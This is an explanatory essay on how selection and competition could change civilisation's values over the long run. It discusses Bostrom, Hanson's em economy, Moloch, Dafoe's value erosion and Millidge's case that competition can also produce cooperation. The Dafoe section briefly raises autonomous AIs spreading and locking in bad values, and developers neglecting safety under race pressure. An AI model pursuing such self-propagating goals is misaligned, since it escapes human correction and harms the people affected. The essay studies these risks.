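# Selection and value change in the long-run future of civilisation

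## How can selection act on a whole civilisation?

Some philosophers, economists and researchers on long-term risk study the far future as a problem in evolution. They use mathematics from biology to ask which customs, institutions, minds or settlements will leave the most successors over thousands or millions of years, and they treat the answer as a forecast of what civilisation will become, whatever people today want. The rival view, more familiar from fiction and politics, is that humanity will either die out or choose its own future.

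In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Assadi's historical example is farming, which yielded more food from a given area than foraging did. Farming communities therefore grew larger and tended to win fights over land, and over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers, and most people would probably have refused the change if asked. Assadi presents this account as a plausible but unsettled reading of the archaeology.

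No single civilisation "evolved" in that story. A civilisation with no neighbours is a population of one, and selection needs a population to work on. What these writers usually have in mind is selection among the parts of a civilisation, which changes the whole by changing the mix. (Civilisations from different planets might one day compete as units, a case that Assadi mentions and leaves aside.)

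### The conditions for selection

Selection is change in the make-up of a population that happens because some types leave more copies than others. Lewontin's much-cited *The Units of Selection* (1970) lists three conditions for it. Individuals must differ (variation). Different types must survive and reproduce at different rates, and so differ in fitness, the expected number of successors a type leaves in a given environment. And offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

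Little in this list is specific to biology. Lewontin noted that offspring could resemble their parents through culture as well as through genes. Selection doesn't require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to species. Such things can be called replicators, meaning anything whose traits pass to its successors by copying, such as a gene, a custom, a program, a probe or a colony. Lewontin also warned in 1970 that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism but almost no direct evidence of it.

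The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) later corrected the list in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointing out that the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. If tall people have more children this generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children people have. He added that copying can be quite inexact, as long as offspring resemble their own parents more than other people's parents. New variants need not arise at random, either. Both points matter for a civilisation, where people copy each other inexactly and create a good deal of novelty deliberately.

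### What might evolve, and how well it fits

Genes fit the conditions best, but human genes respond slowly. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes the present as an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks. Most men don't, because people inherited a liking for sex and for raising children, and contraception now lets them have plenty of sex while raising few children. If technology and social organisation stayed the same for long enough, Bostrom expects that human preferences would evolve to maximise reproduction under those conditions.

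Customs could close it sooner. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average. A rule against contraception that mothers pass to their daughters has high fitness, just as a gene can. But customs also spread between unrelated people, and then counting children is misleading. Bostrom assigns zero fitness to supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who have pledged not to have children. That is right for their genes, but the movement can survive by recruiting. The offspring of a custom are generally hard to count, because a person may pick it up from several sources, keep part of it and deliberately change the rest.

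Firms and states rarely have offspring in the ordinary sense, which makes it harder to see how selection could act on them. The geneticist George Price nevertheless counted the rise of Macedonia, Rome and Muscovy as political selection, and the rise and fall of firms as economic selection, in *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), an essay written around 1971 and published after his death. He could include them because his definition compares amounts before and after. Selection has occurred if the amount of each thing afterwards is non-randomly related to some property it had beforehand. A state that doubles its territory counts for twice as much, and one that disappears counts for nothing.

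Godfrey-Smith is stricter, and is inclined to call the result only a fragment of evolution by natural selection if some individuals die and none reproduce. The stricter view seems more useful for the long run, because eliminating the weakest of thirty states can only select among thirty existing constitutions, whereas copying with changes can keep supplying new ones. Firms come closer to the full process than states do, since rivals imitate their methods and departing staff take those methods to new companies. But in that case the methods are copied, and the firm is what biologists would call the interactor, the thing that succeeds or fails in its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* credits that distinction to the philosopher David Hull.

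Digital minds, meaning minds that run as software, would easily meet most of the conditions for selection if anyone builds them. Bostrom considers uploads, which are detailed emulations of particular human brains. An upload could copy itself almost at once and the copy would need no childhood, so the population might double in days or less. Uploads that did their jobs well could presumably afford more copies. Variation is the condition they would meet least easily, because perfect copies are identical. Until somebody edits a copy or a copying error occurs, selection can only favour some originals over others. It would still be selection if an employer decided which minds to copy, since Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection.

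A colony in space might found daughter colonies whose settlers bring its laws and habits with them, and the colonies that put the most resources into new ships would then found the most daughters. Inheritance is doubtful, though, because a colony that waits a thousand years before sending anyone out may by then have little in common with its founders. Such long waits also limit the number of generations of colonies.

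Selection can act on several of these things at once, and in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mutation in the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell crowd out the normal ones, although a mould that contains only the abnormal kind dies. Selection among particles therefore raises the mutant's share, while selection among moulds lowers it. A government department that grows by taking resources that the rest of the state needs would be a loose political equivalent.

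### How fast a type spreads

The standard description of selection over time is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced for animals (or people) that play games against one another:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f_mean)

Here x_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, f_i is that type's fitness, measured as a growth rate, and f_mean is the average fitness across types, weighted by their shares. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average. Taylor and Jonker allowed this to happen either because individuals have offspring who behave as they do or because individuals switch to whatever behaviour is doing well.

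With only two types the arithmetic is simple, because the ratio of one to the other grows at a constant percentage rate as long as the gap in fitness is constant. Suppose that a type has 1% of the population and leaves 1% more successors per generation than its rival. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 99 to 1, a 9,801-fold rise, and each generation multiplies it by 1.01. So

t = ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 = 9.190 / 0.00995 ≈ 924 generations.

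The type's share of the population grows slowly at first. It is still below 3% after 100 generations and passes half only at generation 462. An advantage of 10% would shorten the whole process to 97 generations, and one of 0.1% would lengthen it to about 9,200.

The effect of a small advantage depends on its size multiplied by the number of generations. If a human generation is 25 years, 924 generations take about 23,000 years, roughly twice as long as people have farmed. If uploads could copy themselves once a day, the same 1% advantage would have the same effect in two and a half years. A trait too weak to matter in recorded history could therefore be decisive in a population that turns over quickly or lasts a very long time.

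All this assumes that the advantage persists, but fitness depends on the environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA that copy themselves with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates the mutant would go from 1% to 99% of the strands in about 52 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

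Assadi similarly argues that technology has changed too fast in recent centuries for any set of institutional practices to become dominant before the conditions that suited it disappeared. He warns that if a civilisation's technology eventually stopped changing, selection would have enough time to make one set dominant.

A type's fitness can also depend on which other types are present and how common they are. According to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), when two types compete, one may replace the other, the two may settle into a stable mixture, or whichever starts out common enough may win. Three types can replace one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. With four types, chaotic dynamics can appear in simulations. A forecast that the fittest type will take over is safe only if the same type stays fittest whatever the mix.

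### Selection and other causes of change

The replicator equation in this form leaves out everything except differences in multiplication. Children here behave exactly like their parents, and nobody learns, forgets or has second thoughts. Price found a way to put those things back. His equation follows the average of some measurable trait, z, from one generation to the next:

w_mean × Δz_mean = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

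Here w is the number of successors a type leaves, and Δ is a change over one generation. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if types with more of the trait leave more successors and negative if they leave fewer. E is an average over the whole parent population.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the formula as follows. If type i had a share q_i before, its successors have a share q_i × w_i / w_mean afterwards. Their average trait is z_i + Δz_i, where Δz_i is the change between parent and offspring. Multiplying the new shares by the new traits, adding up, and subtracting the old average gives the change in the average trait, which has two parts. One part contains only changes in shares and equals Cov(w, z) / w_mean, and Frank identifies it with selection. The other contains only changes within lines of descent, and he describes it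 as everything beyond selection. This second part is usually called "transmission" and includes copying errors, learning, persuasion and deliberate revision.

In a simple example, two groups start out equal in size. One spends 20% of its resources on ends other than growth, such as art, leisure or care for the old, and leaves 1.0 successors per member. The other spends nothing on these and leaves 1.1. Each passes on its habits unchanged, so the transmission term is zero. The average share spent is 10% and average fitness is 1.05. The covariance of share and fitness is the average of their products minus the product of their averages, or 0.100 − 0.105 = −0.005. Dividing by 1.05 gives a change of −0.0048, so the average share falls from 10% to 9.5%.

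If both groups instead leave exactly 1.0 successors, and the spenders' children cut back from 20% to 19% because they think their parents were extravagant, the average again falls from 10% to 9.5%. The averages alone therefore can't show whether the fall came from one group outcompeting the other, as in the first case, or from people changing their habits, as in this one.

This is the difference between value erosion and the wider category of value drift. Value drift is any change over time, from any cause, in the values that guide an agent or a society, so it can occur through either term of the equation. Value erosion, a term Assadi credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is the loss of valued things because those who sacrifice them outcompete those who keep them. In Price's notation, it is a negative covariance between fitness and something that people value. A country whose people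 are persuaded to give up their old religion has undergone value drift but not value erosion. Better arguments or better schools might bring the extravagant children back to 20%, but they would not help the spenders in the earlier example, who were outcompeted without changing their values.

The two terms can cancel. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth varies, runs in families and leads to more children, yet its distribution never changes. In his numerical version, twelve people have wealth of 2, 1.67 or 1.33. Selection alone would raise the average by 0.11 in a generation, but some heirs end up poorer than their parents, which lowers it by 0.11. This is mildly encouraging for a civilisation, since a steady effort to teach or restore a value can in principle hold its level against selection. In the example of the two groups, an upward revision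 of about half a percentage point by everyone, every generation, would offset selection for as long as the covariance stayed the same.

Whether a change counts as selection or transmission depends on which units are being counted. When foragers under pressure from their neighbours took up farming, a scholar who counts communities will class the change as transmission, because the community survived and changed its ways, while one who counts practices will class it as selection, because farming spread to another community. Both classifications are correct, so the calculation alone cannot show whether competition caused a change, and anyone who claims to have found value erosion has to say which units were competing.

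Frank quotes critics who go further. The biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield call the equation the equivalent of a tautology, and a paper by Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likens it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the other side. Frank agrees that the equation is true by algebra, as he had written in 1995, but replies that much useful mathematics consists of rewriting one thing as another. He also concedes that in its abstract form it cannot follow a population through repeated rounds of selection. Following the two groups further requires an extra assumption. If habits and fitnesses never change, for instance, average spending falls to 5.6% after ten generations and to under 0.2% after fifty.

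### Luck in small populations

Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the replicator equation describes either an infinitely large population or averages over many populations. Genes in a large species are numerous enough to come close to this, but states are not, and the first few colonies in space would not be either.

Suppose that five of ten colonies support an orchestra, and that having one doesn't affect a colony's fitness. Each colony in the next generation imitates a randomly chosen colony from the previous one. The expected number of orchestras is still five, but the standard deviation is 1.6, so the share of colonies with one could easily rise from 50% to about 66% or fall to about 34%. If this continues for long enough, either every colony will have an orchestra or none will. Biologists call this process random drift, which is distinct from value drift but can cause it.

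In a population of 10,000 colonies, the typical random jump shrinks to half a percentage point. A 1% advantage moves an evenly split population by about a quarter of a point per generation. This is still smaller than the typical jump, but it goes in the same direction every generation, while the jumps vary in direction. With ten colonies, the advantage would hardly show. Chance matters most when a type is new. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a single newcomer with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line, even in a huge population. The figure of 924 generations applies to a type that has already survived this early stage.

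Price did not regard luck as selection. He remarked that a housewife who had bought "selected eggs" would object on learning that someone had selected them at random. But his equation holds exactly for the numbers of successors that types actually leave, so its selection term, the covariance, would include a lucky run for the orchestras. To keep chance out of that term, one has to use expected numbers of successors and enter the luck separately.

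### Why what spreads need not be good

Bostrom calls the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing better things, since it has already produced minds, language and science, the "Panglossian view". He objects, first, that this record may be luck. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would be living on one of the others, so they are badly placed to judge from their own history. Second, even if the trend has been reliable so far, it could reverse if minds and pleasures that once helped their owners to reproduce stopped doing so.

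The replicator equation also allows an even plainer failure, in which selection lowers average fitness. Suppose that communities meet in random pairs. Two that respect each other's land both grow at 3% a year, and two raiders both grow at 1%. When a raider meets a peaceful community, the raider grows at 4% and the peaceful community does not grow. Raiders therefore grow one percentage point faster than peaceful communities in any mixture, and they go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 919 years. Over the same period, average growth falls from nearly 3% to just above 1%, whereas every community would have grown at 3% if none had raided.

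Neither equation contains a term for goodness. If z stands for kindness, or for the number of orchestras, the sign of the covariance depends on how that trait affects growth in that environment. It may well be positive. Assadi grants that the present world contains many good things and is largely the product of evolution, so fitness and moral desirability may be correlated. But he regards them as different properties, and sees no reason to expect a perfect correlation without a further argument. If the best possible futures are many times better than the good ones, even a fairly strong correlation could leave most of the possible value unrealised.

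## Why might competition remove what people value?

If fitness and value were only imperfectly correlated, the world would still contain plenty of good. Bostrom asked in 2004 whether the correlation might disappear altogether, so that competition eliminated everything people care about while wealth and technology kept growing. He wanted to show that nobody has good grounds for ruling this out, though he did not predict it.

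### Bostrom's argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Some agents will give up consciousness, leisure or other valued things if that helps them to multiply or to gain resources.
2. In the environment of the future, it will help.
3. The successors of these agents will mostly resemble them.
4. No authority will change the rules so that agents who keep the valued things do better.

If all four premises are true, the agents who make the sacrifice will end up with nearly all the resources, even if they start as a tiny minority. Bostrom calls agents who refuse the sacrifice "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He assumes that some agents would be willing to make it, since at least some people alive today would upload themselves, make many copies and happily give up leisure if they could. The premise about authority would be false in a world with a singleton, his term for a world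 order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Most of the dispute is about whether the sacrifice would give agents a competitive advantage, and Bostrom offers two scenarios in which it does.

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload no longer has to know arithmetic, because it can buy time on an arithmetic module. It can outsource language in the same way, and eventually decisions about its own life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, may enjoy it, but they produce less and fall behind their competitors. In the end the economy may consist of modules and vast assemblies of modules, none of which resembles a human mind.

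Bostrom worries that this economy might contain no conscious beings, though he does not object to minds made of silicon. Most people value corporations and states only for what they do for human beings, and see nothing wrong with deleting a piece of code. A society made up only of such things could be far richer and cleverer than the present one, but it would contain no one who could benefit.

The scenario assumes that minds of roughly human size are inefficient, which may be false. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might have to be matched to a particular language module, and both to a particular decision-maker. The most efficient unit could then be about as complex as a human mind. He compares this to the question in economics of why companies do some jobs themselves instead of buying them in. Nobody knows whether splitting minds into modules would be more efficient, or whether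 a system of modules would lack consciousness.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun" the workers remain conscious, but the fittest do nothing except drab, repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Love, humour, sport and friendship have disappeared because they take time. The title may be misleading, since a mind that only works might love working. Assadi suggests that digital minds under competition might evolve more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Selection would presumably favour whichever motive made them do more work, and there is no evidence yet on which one would.

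### Why play might stop paying

People have always danced, joked and told stories, even in the Pleistocene, when life was hard. Bostrom accepts this and argues that such behaviour helped people reproduce because it worked as a costly signal. Only a fit peacock can support an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get fit mates. Someone with energy to spare for dancing likewise displays a quality that others can't easily observe directly and weaker rivals can't easily fake. If future minds also have to prove their worth to one another, art and play might survive as signals.

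Bostrom doubts that the need for costly display would preserve what people value. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract. Easier ways to prove one's qualities may also become available. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most display unnecessary. Any display that survived might also have no value in itself. Bostrom's example is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

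The point about auditing is probably the strongest, because it would apply to any mind that others could read. But play may have uses other than display. If it also gives practice or builds trust between partners, competition would remove it only if those uses disappeared too.

### The Malthusian argument

Bostrom's scenarios require intense competition, but most people in rich countries face little of it. The economist Robin Hanson argues that this is temporary. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that most of humanity's distant descendants will live near subsistence if they are free to have as many children as they like.

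Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that higher wages lead workers to raise more surviving children, who then compete for work and bring wages back down. A Malthusian condition is one in which population grows until average income falls to subsistence. Income per head grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus that of population. Output has grown faster than population for two centuries, but Hanson thinks that output growth must eventually fall close to zero, while population growth need not fall with it.

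Compound growth supplies the reason. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would be multiplied by

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86.

Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, according to *Limits To Growth*, another of Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias. Each atom would therefore have to support 10^16 economies the size of today's. Hanson's own example is more extreme, because he assumes that output keeps doubling every fifteen years and so grows by a factor of 10^200.

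Moving to other stars would only postpone the problem. *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009), a post on the blog Unenumerated, credits Anders Sandberg with observing that resources can grow only polynomially as settlers spread out, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. Even at the speed of light, the volume settlers have reached grows as the cube of the time t, in years, since they left, so its annual growth rate is 3/t. That is 0.03% after 10,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. A population growing by 0.1% a year would be growing faster than its territory after 3,000 years.

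Another economist, Bryan Caplan, objected that living standards might rise for ever without more matter, because in a good enough virtual reality everyone could rule a universe. Hanson replied with a hypothetical bet. Someone at subsistence can have either today's average income, about twenty times higher, or a chance at an income 10^140 times higher that pays out only if sixty-nine ten-sided dice all come up 1. If he is moderately risk-averse, valuing income by its square root, he should choose the dice. Hanson doesn't believe any experience could be worth that gamble to a human, though he allows that somebody might design creatures who felt differently.

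His reply depends on physics and on a judgement about human enjoyment that not everyone shares. The writer Holden Karnofsky made the same case about 8,200 years of growth at 2%. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he reports that some readers found such growth obviously impossible, while others thought creativity could keep improving life without using more materials.

Even if economic growth ends, population would still have to catch up with output before average income fell to subsistence, and in rich countries people have had fewer children as their incomes rose. Hanson answers that some groups, such as Hutterites, Mormons and Hmong, grow much faster than their neighbours. A group that starts as one person in 10,000 and grows by 2% a year would be as large as the rest of the population in about 465 years, if the rest stayed the same size. Hanson puts average income at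 about twenty times subsistence. If output then grew by 0.1% a year and population by 1%, average income would fall to subsistence in about 335 years.

The argument is weakest on inheritance, because it requires children of large families to stay in the group and want large families themselves, century after century. If enough of them leave, their departure can cancel the group's advantage. Bostrom cites research on Western women that found a genetic influence on fertility and about 20% higher reproductive success among Roman Catholics than among women of other religions. So a tendency towards larger families can be inherited, but this doesn't show that it would survive twenty generations of exposure to schools, cities and neighbours with smaller families.

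### Workers who can be copied

Digital minds would greatly shorten the timetable. If a population of uploads doubled every day while output stayed the same, income per head would fall to a twentieth of its starting level in less than five days. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme could not prevent this, because a government that guaranteed every new copy an income would soon go bankrupt.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such an economy in detail. Its inhabitants are uploads, or "ems", who work most of the time and live mostly in virtual reality. Most are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task, while ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins of this economy. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, Hanson explains that competition would push ems' wages down to nearly the full cost of the computer hardware that runs them. Even unusually able ems would earn little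 extra, because an employer could order another copy.

Hanson assumes that enough ems (brain emulations) agree to be copied and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with one another. The first assumption is plausible, since a few willing originals could supply any number of copies, but the second is less certain. Human wages could also fall below the subsistence level Malthus described, because running a machine can cost less than feeding a person. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case for artificial workers in general. If some essential input stays scarce, a large number of these workers could make human labour worth less than it costs to keep a human alive.

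Hanson expects ems to behave much like the people they were copied from. Caplan, commenting on the book on Econlib (2016), objected that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity and would probably pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If Caplan is right, employers could get something close to Bostrom's workers just by choosing whom to copy, without editing any minds. Hanson thinks people living near subsistence will still be "basically happy", though he gives no argument for this in the 2009 essay.

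### Outnumbered but not extinct

In an earlier exchange on Econlib (2009), Caplan accepted most of Hanson's reasoning but found the result less frightening. He argued that a family that wants to stay rich can have fewer children and put the savings into land or other assets that gain value as population rises. Its descendants will be a shrinking share of humanity, but they need not die out. "Subsistence" would mean only that the average person could afford no more than two children. Entertainment, art and science might be very cheap by then, and anyone who had one child fewer could afford a great deal of all three.

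Bostrom also distinguishes between dying out and shrinking as a share of the whole, but he regards both as disasters. Even if the number of eudaemonic agents never fell, they would still have lost everything they could have done with the resources that others took. If they kept the whole solar system, which has about 10^57 atoms on Hanson's figures, and others took the rest of the galaxy, they would hold one part in ten trillion of the galaxy's atoms. Readers who care mainly that good lives continue may find Caplan's future acceptable, but those who care how many good lives there are will not.

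They might not keep even that. Caplan's family depends on property rights, and more numerous or powerful neighbours might take its land by force or by changing the law. Its values also have to survive, so converts must replace any descendants who abandon them. And most people may not pay. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, but who each spend their money on something else because one contribution makes no noticeable difference.

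### Moloch and value erosion

Competition can destroy something valuable even without population growth or digital minds. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander discusses "multipolar traps", in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing some other value, and those who refuse fall behind. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, they are back in the same relative positions and the value is gone. Alexander takes the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. According to the extracts in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he uses it because no agent is in charge of such a system.

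In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the essay and counts fourteen of these situations. In one, fishermen would all benefit if everyone used filters, but they can't punish those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month in clean water. A filter costs $300 a month, and each farm without one lowers every farm's monthly income by $8. Each farm earns $700 if all of them use filters and $200 if none do. But whatever the others do, a farmer who removes his filter saves $300 a month and loses only $8.

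All the farmers regret the outcome and none has changed his values, so this differs from a contest in which holding certain values puts people at a disadvantage. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume 100% selfishness, and that 95% would give a much more hopeful picture. If 95% selfishness means counting other people's losses at 5% of one's own, it is enough only when the harm to others is more than twenty times the private gain. In the lake example, a farmer gains $292 by removing his filter and costs the others $792 in total, so he would keep it only if he counted their losses at about 37% or more of his own.

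Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argues that intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against performance. He calls this problem value erosion, and generalises it from the case of AI developers who neglect safety because they are racing one another. His suggested present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he fears the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values.

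Dafoe's account covers both people who give up their values under pressure and the spread of people who never held them. The EA Forum's entry on *Value erosion* mentions only the spread. The difference affects how fast values could erode. Bostrom points out that powers that expect to lose may cut back on values that put them at a disadvantage, even before a rival overruns them. A society could then lose those values within a few years, whereas its rivals might take centuries to outgrow it.

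### Farming as a precedent

Farming is the main historical example of competition removing what people value. The geographer Jared Diamond called its adoption "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi disagrees with the word "mistake", because no one was in a position to choose. Stone Age communities had no way to decide together whether to farm, and those that kept foraging faced larger farming populations nearby. Dafoe describes the general pattern in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that everyone else must eventually adopt the ways of the group with the advantage or lose their resources to it.

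Assadi cites two works by anthropologists, Larsen (1995) and Lambert (2009), for the claim that early farmers were worse fed and more diseased. Such evidence comes largely from skeletons, because poor diet and infection can mark bones and teeth. But many diseases kill too quickly to mark the bone, so a skeleton with lesions may belong to someone hardy enough to live for years with an illness that killed others in days. More lesions could therefore mean that people were sicker or that they were hardier, a problem archaeologists call the osteological paradox.

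Poor health among farmers would also not prove that their neighbours forced them into farming. The first farmers may have eaten better and raised more children, until there were too many people to go back to foraging. A community could fall into this kind of Malthusian trap without any pressure from its neighbours.

Farmers lived near subsistence for thousands of years and still sang, joked and loved their children. So poverty and competition are not enough by themselves to eliminate most of what Bostrom worries about losing. These traits may have lasted because they were useful, or because human genes change slowly. Editable digital minds would not have the protection of slow genetic change.

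### Is the present an exception?

Modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example, which he admits readers may dispute, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Some constitutions and many features of world religions have also lasted without obviously being the most competitive arrangements. If competition were as powerful as the argument supposes, one might expect it to have removed such practices and institutions already.

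Assadi's view that rapid technological change has interrupted selection partly answers this objection. He also argues, following Hanson, that if growth in income per head must end, the modern period may be a brief gap between two Malthusian ages, and future people struggling to survive will have less to spare for their ideals. Hanson calls the gap a "dreamtime", in which wealth protects people from their mistakes and lets them live long and happily with beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

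These replies explain why practices that are a competitive disadvantage could survive today even if the argument is right. They also make the argument difficult to test, since anyone can attribute a surviving practice to the exceptional times. And they assume that technological change will eventually slow down and that nothing else will limit births. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list compiled in response to Hanson's posts, begins with six ways to avoid a future near subsistence, and warns against calling any outcome inevitable without first asking whether the list of exceptions is complete. A reader of Hanson's essay suggested an exception that seems quite likely, which is that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it starts to cause them problems.

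The limit on material growth is the best-supported step in the argument. Whether children inherit a tendency to have large families is an open question, but demographers could make progress on it by following high-fertility groups and counting how many children leave the group. Nobody can yet collect the corresponding data on digital minds. Experiments might one day show whether such minds are possible, whether human-sized ones would be efficient, and whether enjoyment makes them work better or worse. It is much less clear what experiment could show that a mind had lost consciousness if it went on working just as well.

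## Could competition also produce what people value?

Love, curiosity and a sense of justice all evolved, mostly while the creatures that had them were competing hard for food and mates. The AI researcher Beren Millidge based a keynote on this fact in December 2025, at a San Diego workshop on the world after artificial general intelligence. He considered a future he calls "AI polytheism", in which a great many AI systems compete and none rules. On the pessimistic view, which he takes from Alexander's essay on Moloch, competition would strip these systems of their values and leave identical maximisers of resources. Millidge answers that Malthusian competition has already produced human beings, so a model in which it can only destroy values must be wrong somewhere.

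By itself, this shows only that competition can produce values. It may have done so in humans by luck, as Bostrom argued against the "Panglossian view". Millidge therefore needs to explain how competition produces values and why it might do so again.

### Why one type need not win everything

Millidge uses plankton as an example of competition without uniformity. They live in water that is much the same everywhere and compete for the same sunlight, yet there is a huge variety of them, and no perfect species has replaced the rest. He attributes this partly to limited energy. An organism that spends more energy on growth has less for defence, so none can be best at everything and specialising is an advantage. Improving any single ability also tends to bring smaller and smaller benefits, and each new species creates niches for others.

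Millidge gives most weight to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. As a successful species spreads, its rivals gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. He compares this to politics, where weaker parties ally against anyone who seems about to take over.

Frequency dependence preserves variety only when it is strong enough to cancel a type's whole advantage before it replaces the others. Suppose a new type grows 2 percentage points a year faster than its rivals while it is rare, but loses 0.25 points of that lead for every 10% of the population it takes over. The lead disappears when the type reaches 80% of the population, and the other types keep the remaining 20%. If it lost less than 0.2 points for every 10%, it would replace them all, because it would still be ahead as it approached 100%.

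Competition may have no overall winner, because types can beat one another in a cycle. For this reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness.

Plankton are weaker evidence than they seem that competition produces variety. Ecologists have long puzzled over their diversity, and one standard explanation is that conditions in the water change before any species can outcompete the rest. If that is right, the variety might not survive in a stable environment. Human markets don't always produce variety either, and Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published an article arguing that competition can make products more alike because of herding. Variety also isn't the same as value, since a thousand species of mindless machine might be no better than one. Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values.

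### Cooperation as a way to win

Millidge argues that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. If everyone is fighting alone, a few who form a group will usually beat the rest. But a group is stable only if it can stop its members from cheating, and he thinks many human values began as ways of doing this. Affection and friendship support mutual help. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to punish. (He explains play and curiosity as drives to explore.) Societies then turned these drives into teachable ideas such as duty, charity and justice, which each generation made more abstract. Many other mammals seem to have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so he thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

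The standard model of this process is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The raiders who took over in the earlier example faced the same kind of payoffs.

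Now suppose that after every round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so that the average game lasts 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds. Some players are reciprocators, who cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever their partner did last. The others always defect. The expected totals are:

- two reciprocators get 3 × 10 = 30 each;
- a reciprocator who meets a defector gets 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, and the defector gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14;
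- two defectors get 10 each.

If reciprocators make up a share p of the population and players meet at random, a reciprocator averages 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p, while a defector averages 14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p. Reciprocators do better when 17p > 1, or when they make up more than 1/17 (about 6%) of the population. Above that level they spread until they have replaced the defectors. Selection then raises the average payoff from about 10 to 30, whereas it lowered the average in the raiders example.

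Below 6% the reciprocators die out, so the first few need either luck or enough games with one another. A few reciprocators among defectors will spread if more than 1/21 of their games, just under 5%, are with each other. At exactly 1/21, they earn an average of 30 × 1/21 + 9 × 20/21 = 10, the same as the defectors.

The result depends heavily on how long relationships last. If the chance of another round is d, reciprocators must make up more than (1 − d) / (3d − 1) of the population to win. At d = 0.6, when games last 2.5 rounds on average, they need more than half the population. At d = 0.5 or below, they can't win from any starting share. If both players know which round will be the last, cooperation can break down altogether, because neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

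Millidge calls a forgiving version of this strategy optimal, which is too strong, because the best strategy depends on the population. Among constant defectors, a lone reciprocator gets 9 over ten rounds, while the defectors get 10 from each other. Defection can also return after the defectors have gone. Unconditional cooperators then do exactly as well as reciprocators, and random drift can make them common. A defector gets 50 from an unconditional cooperator, so if more than four-ninths of the population cooperate unconditionally, a new defector will average more than the 30 that cooperators get from each other, and defection will start to spread.

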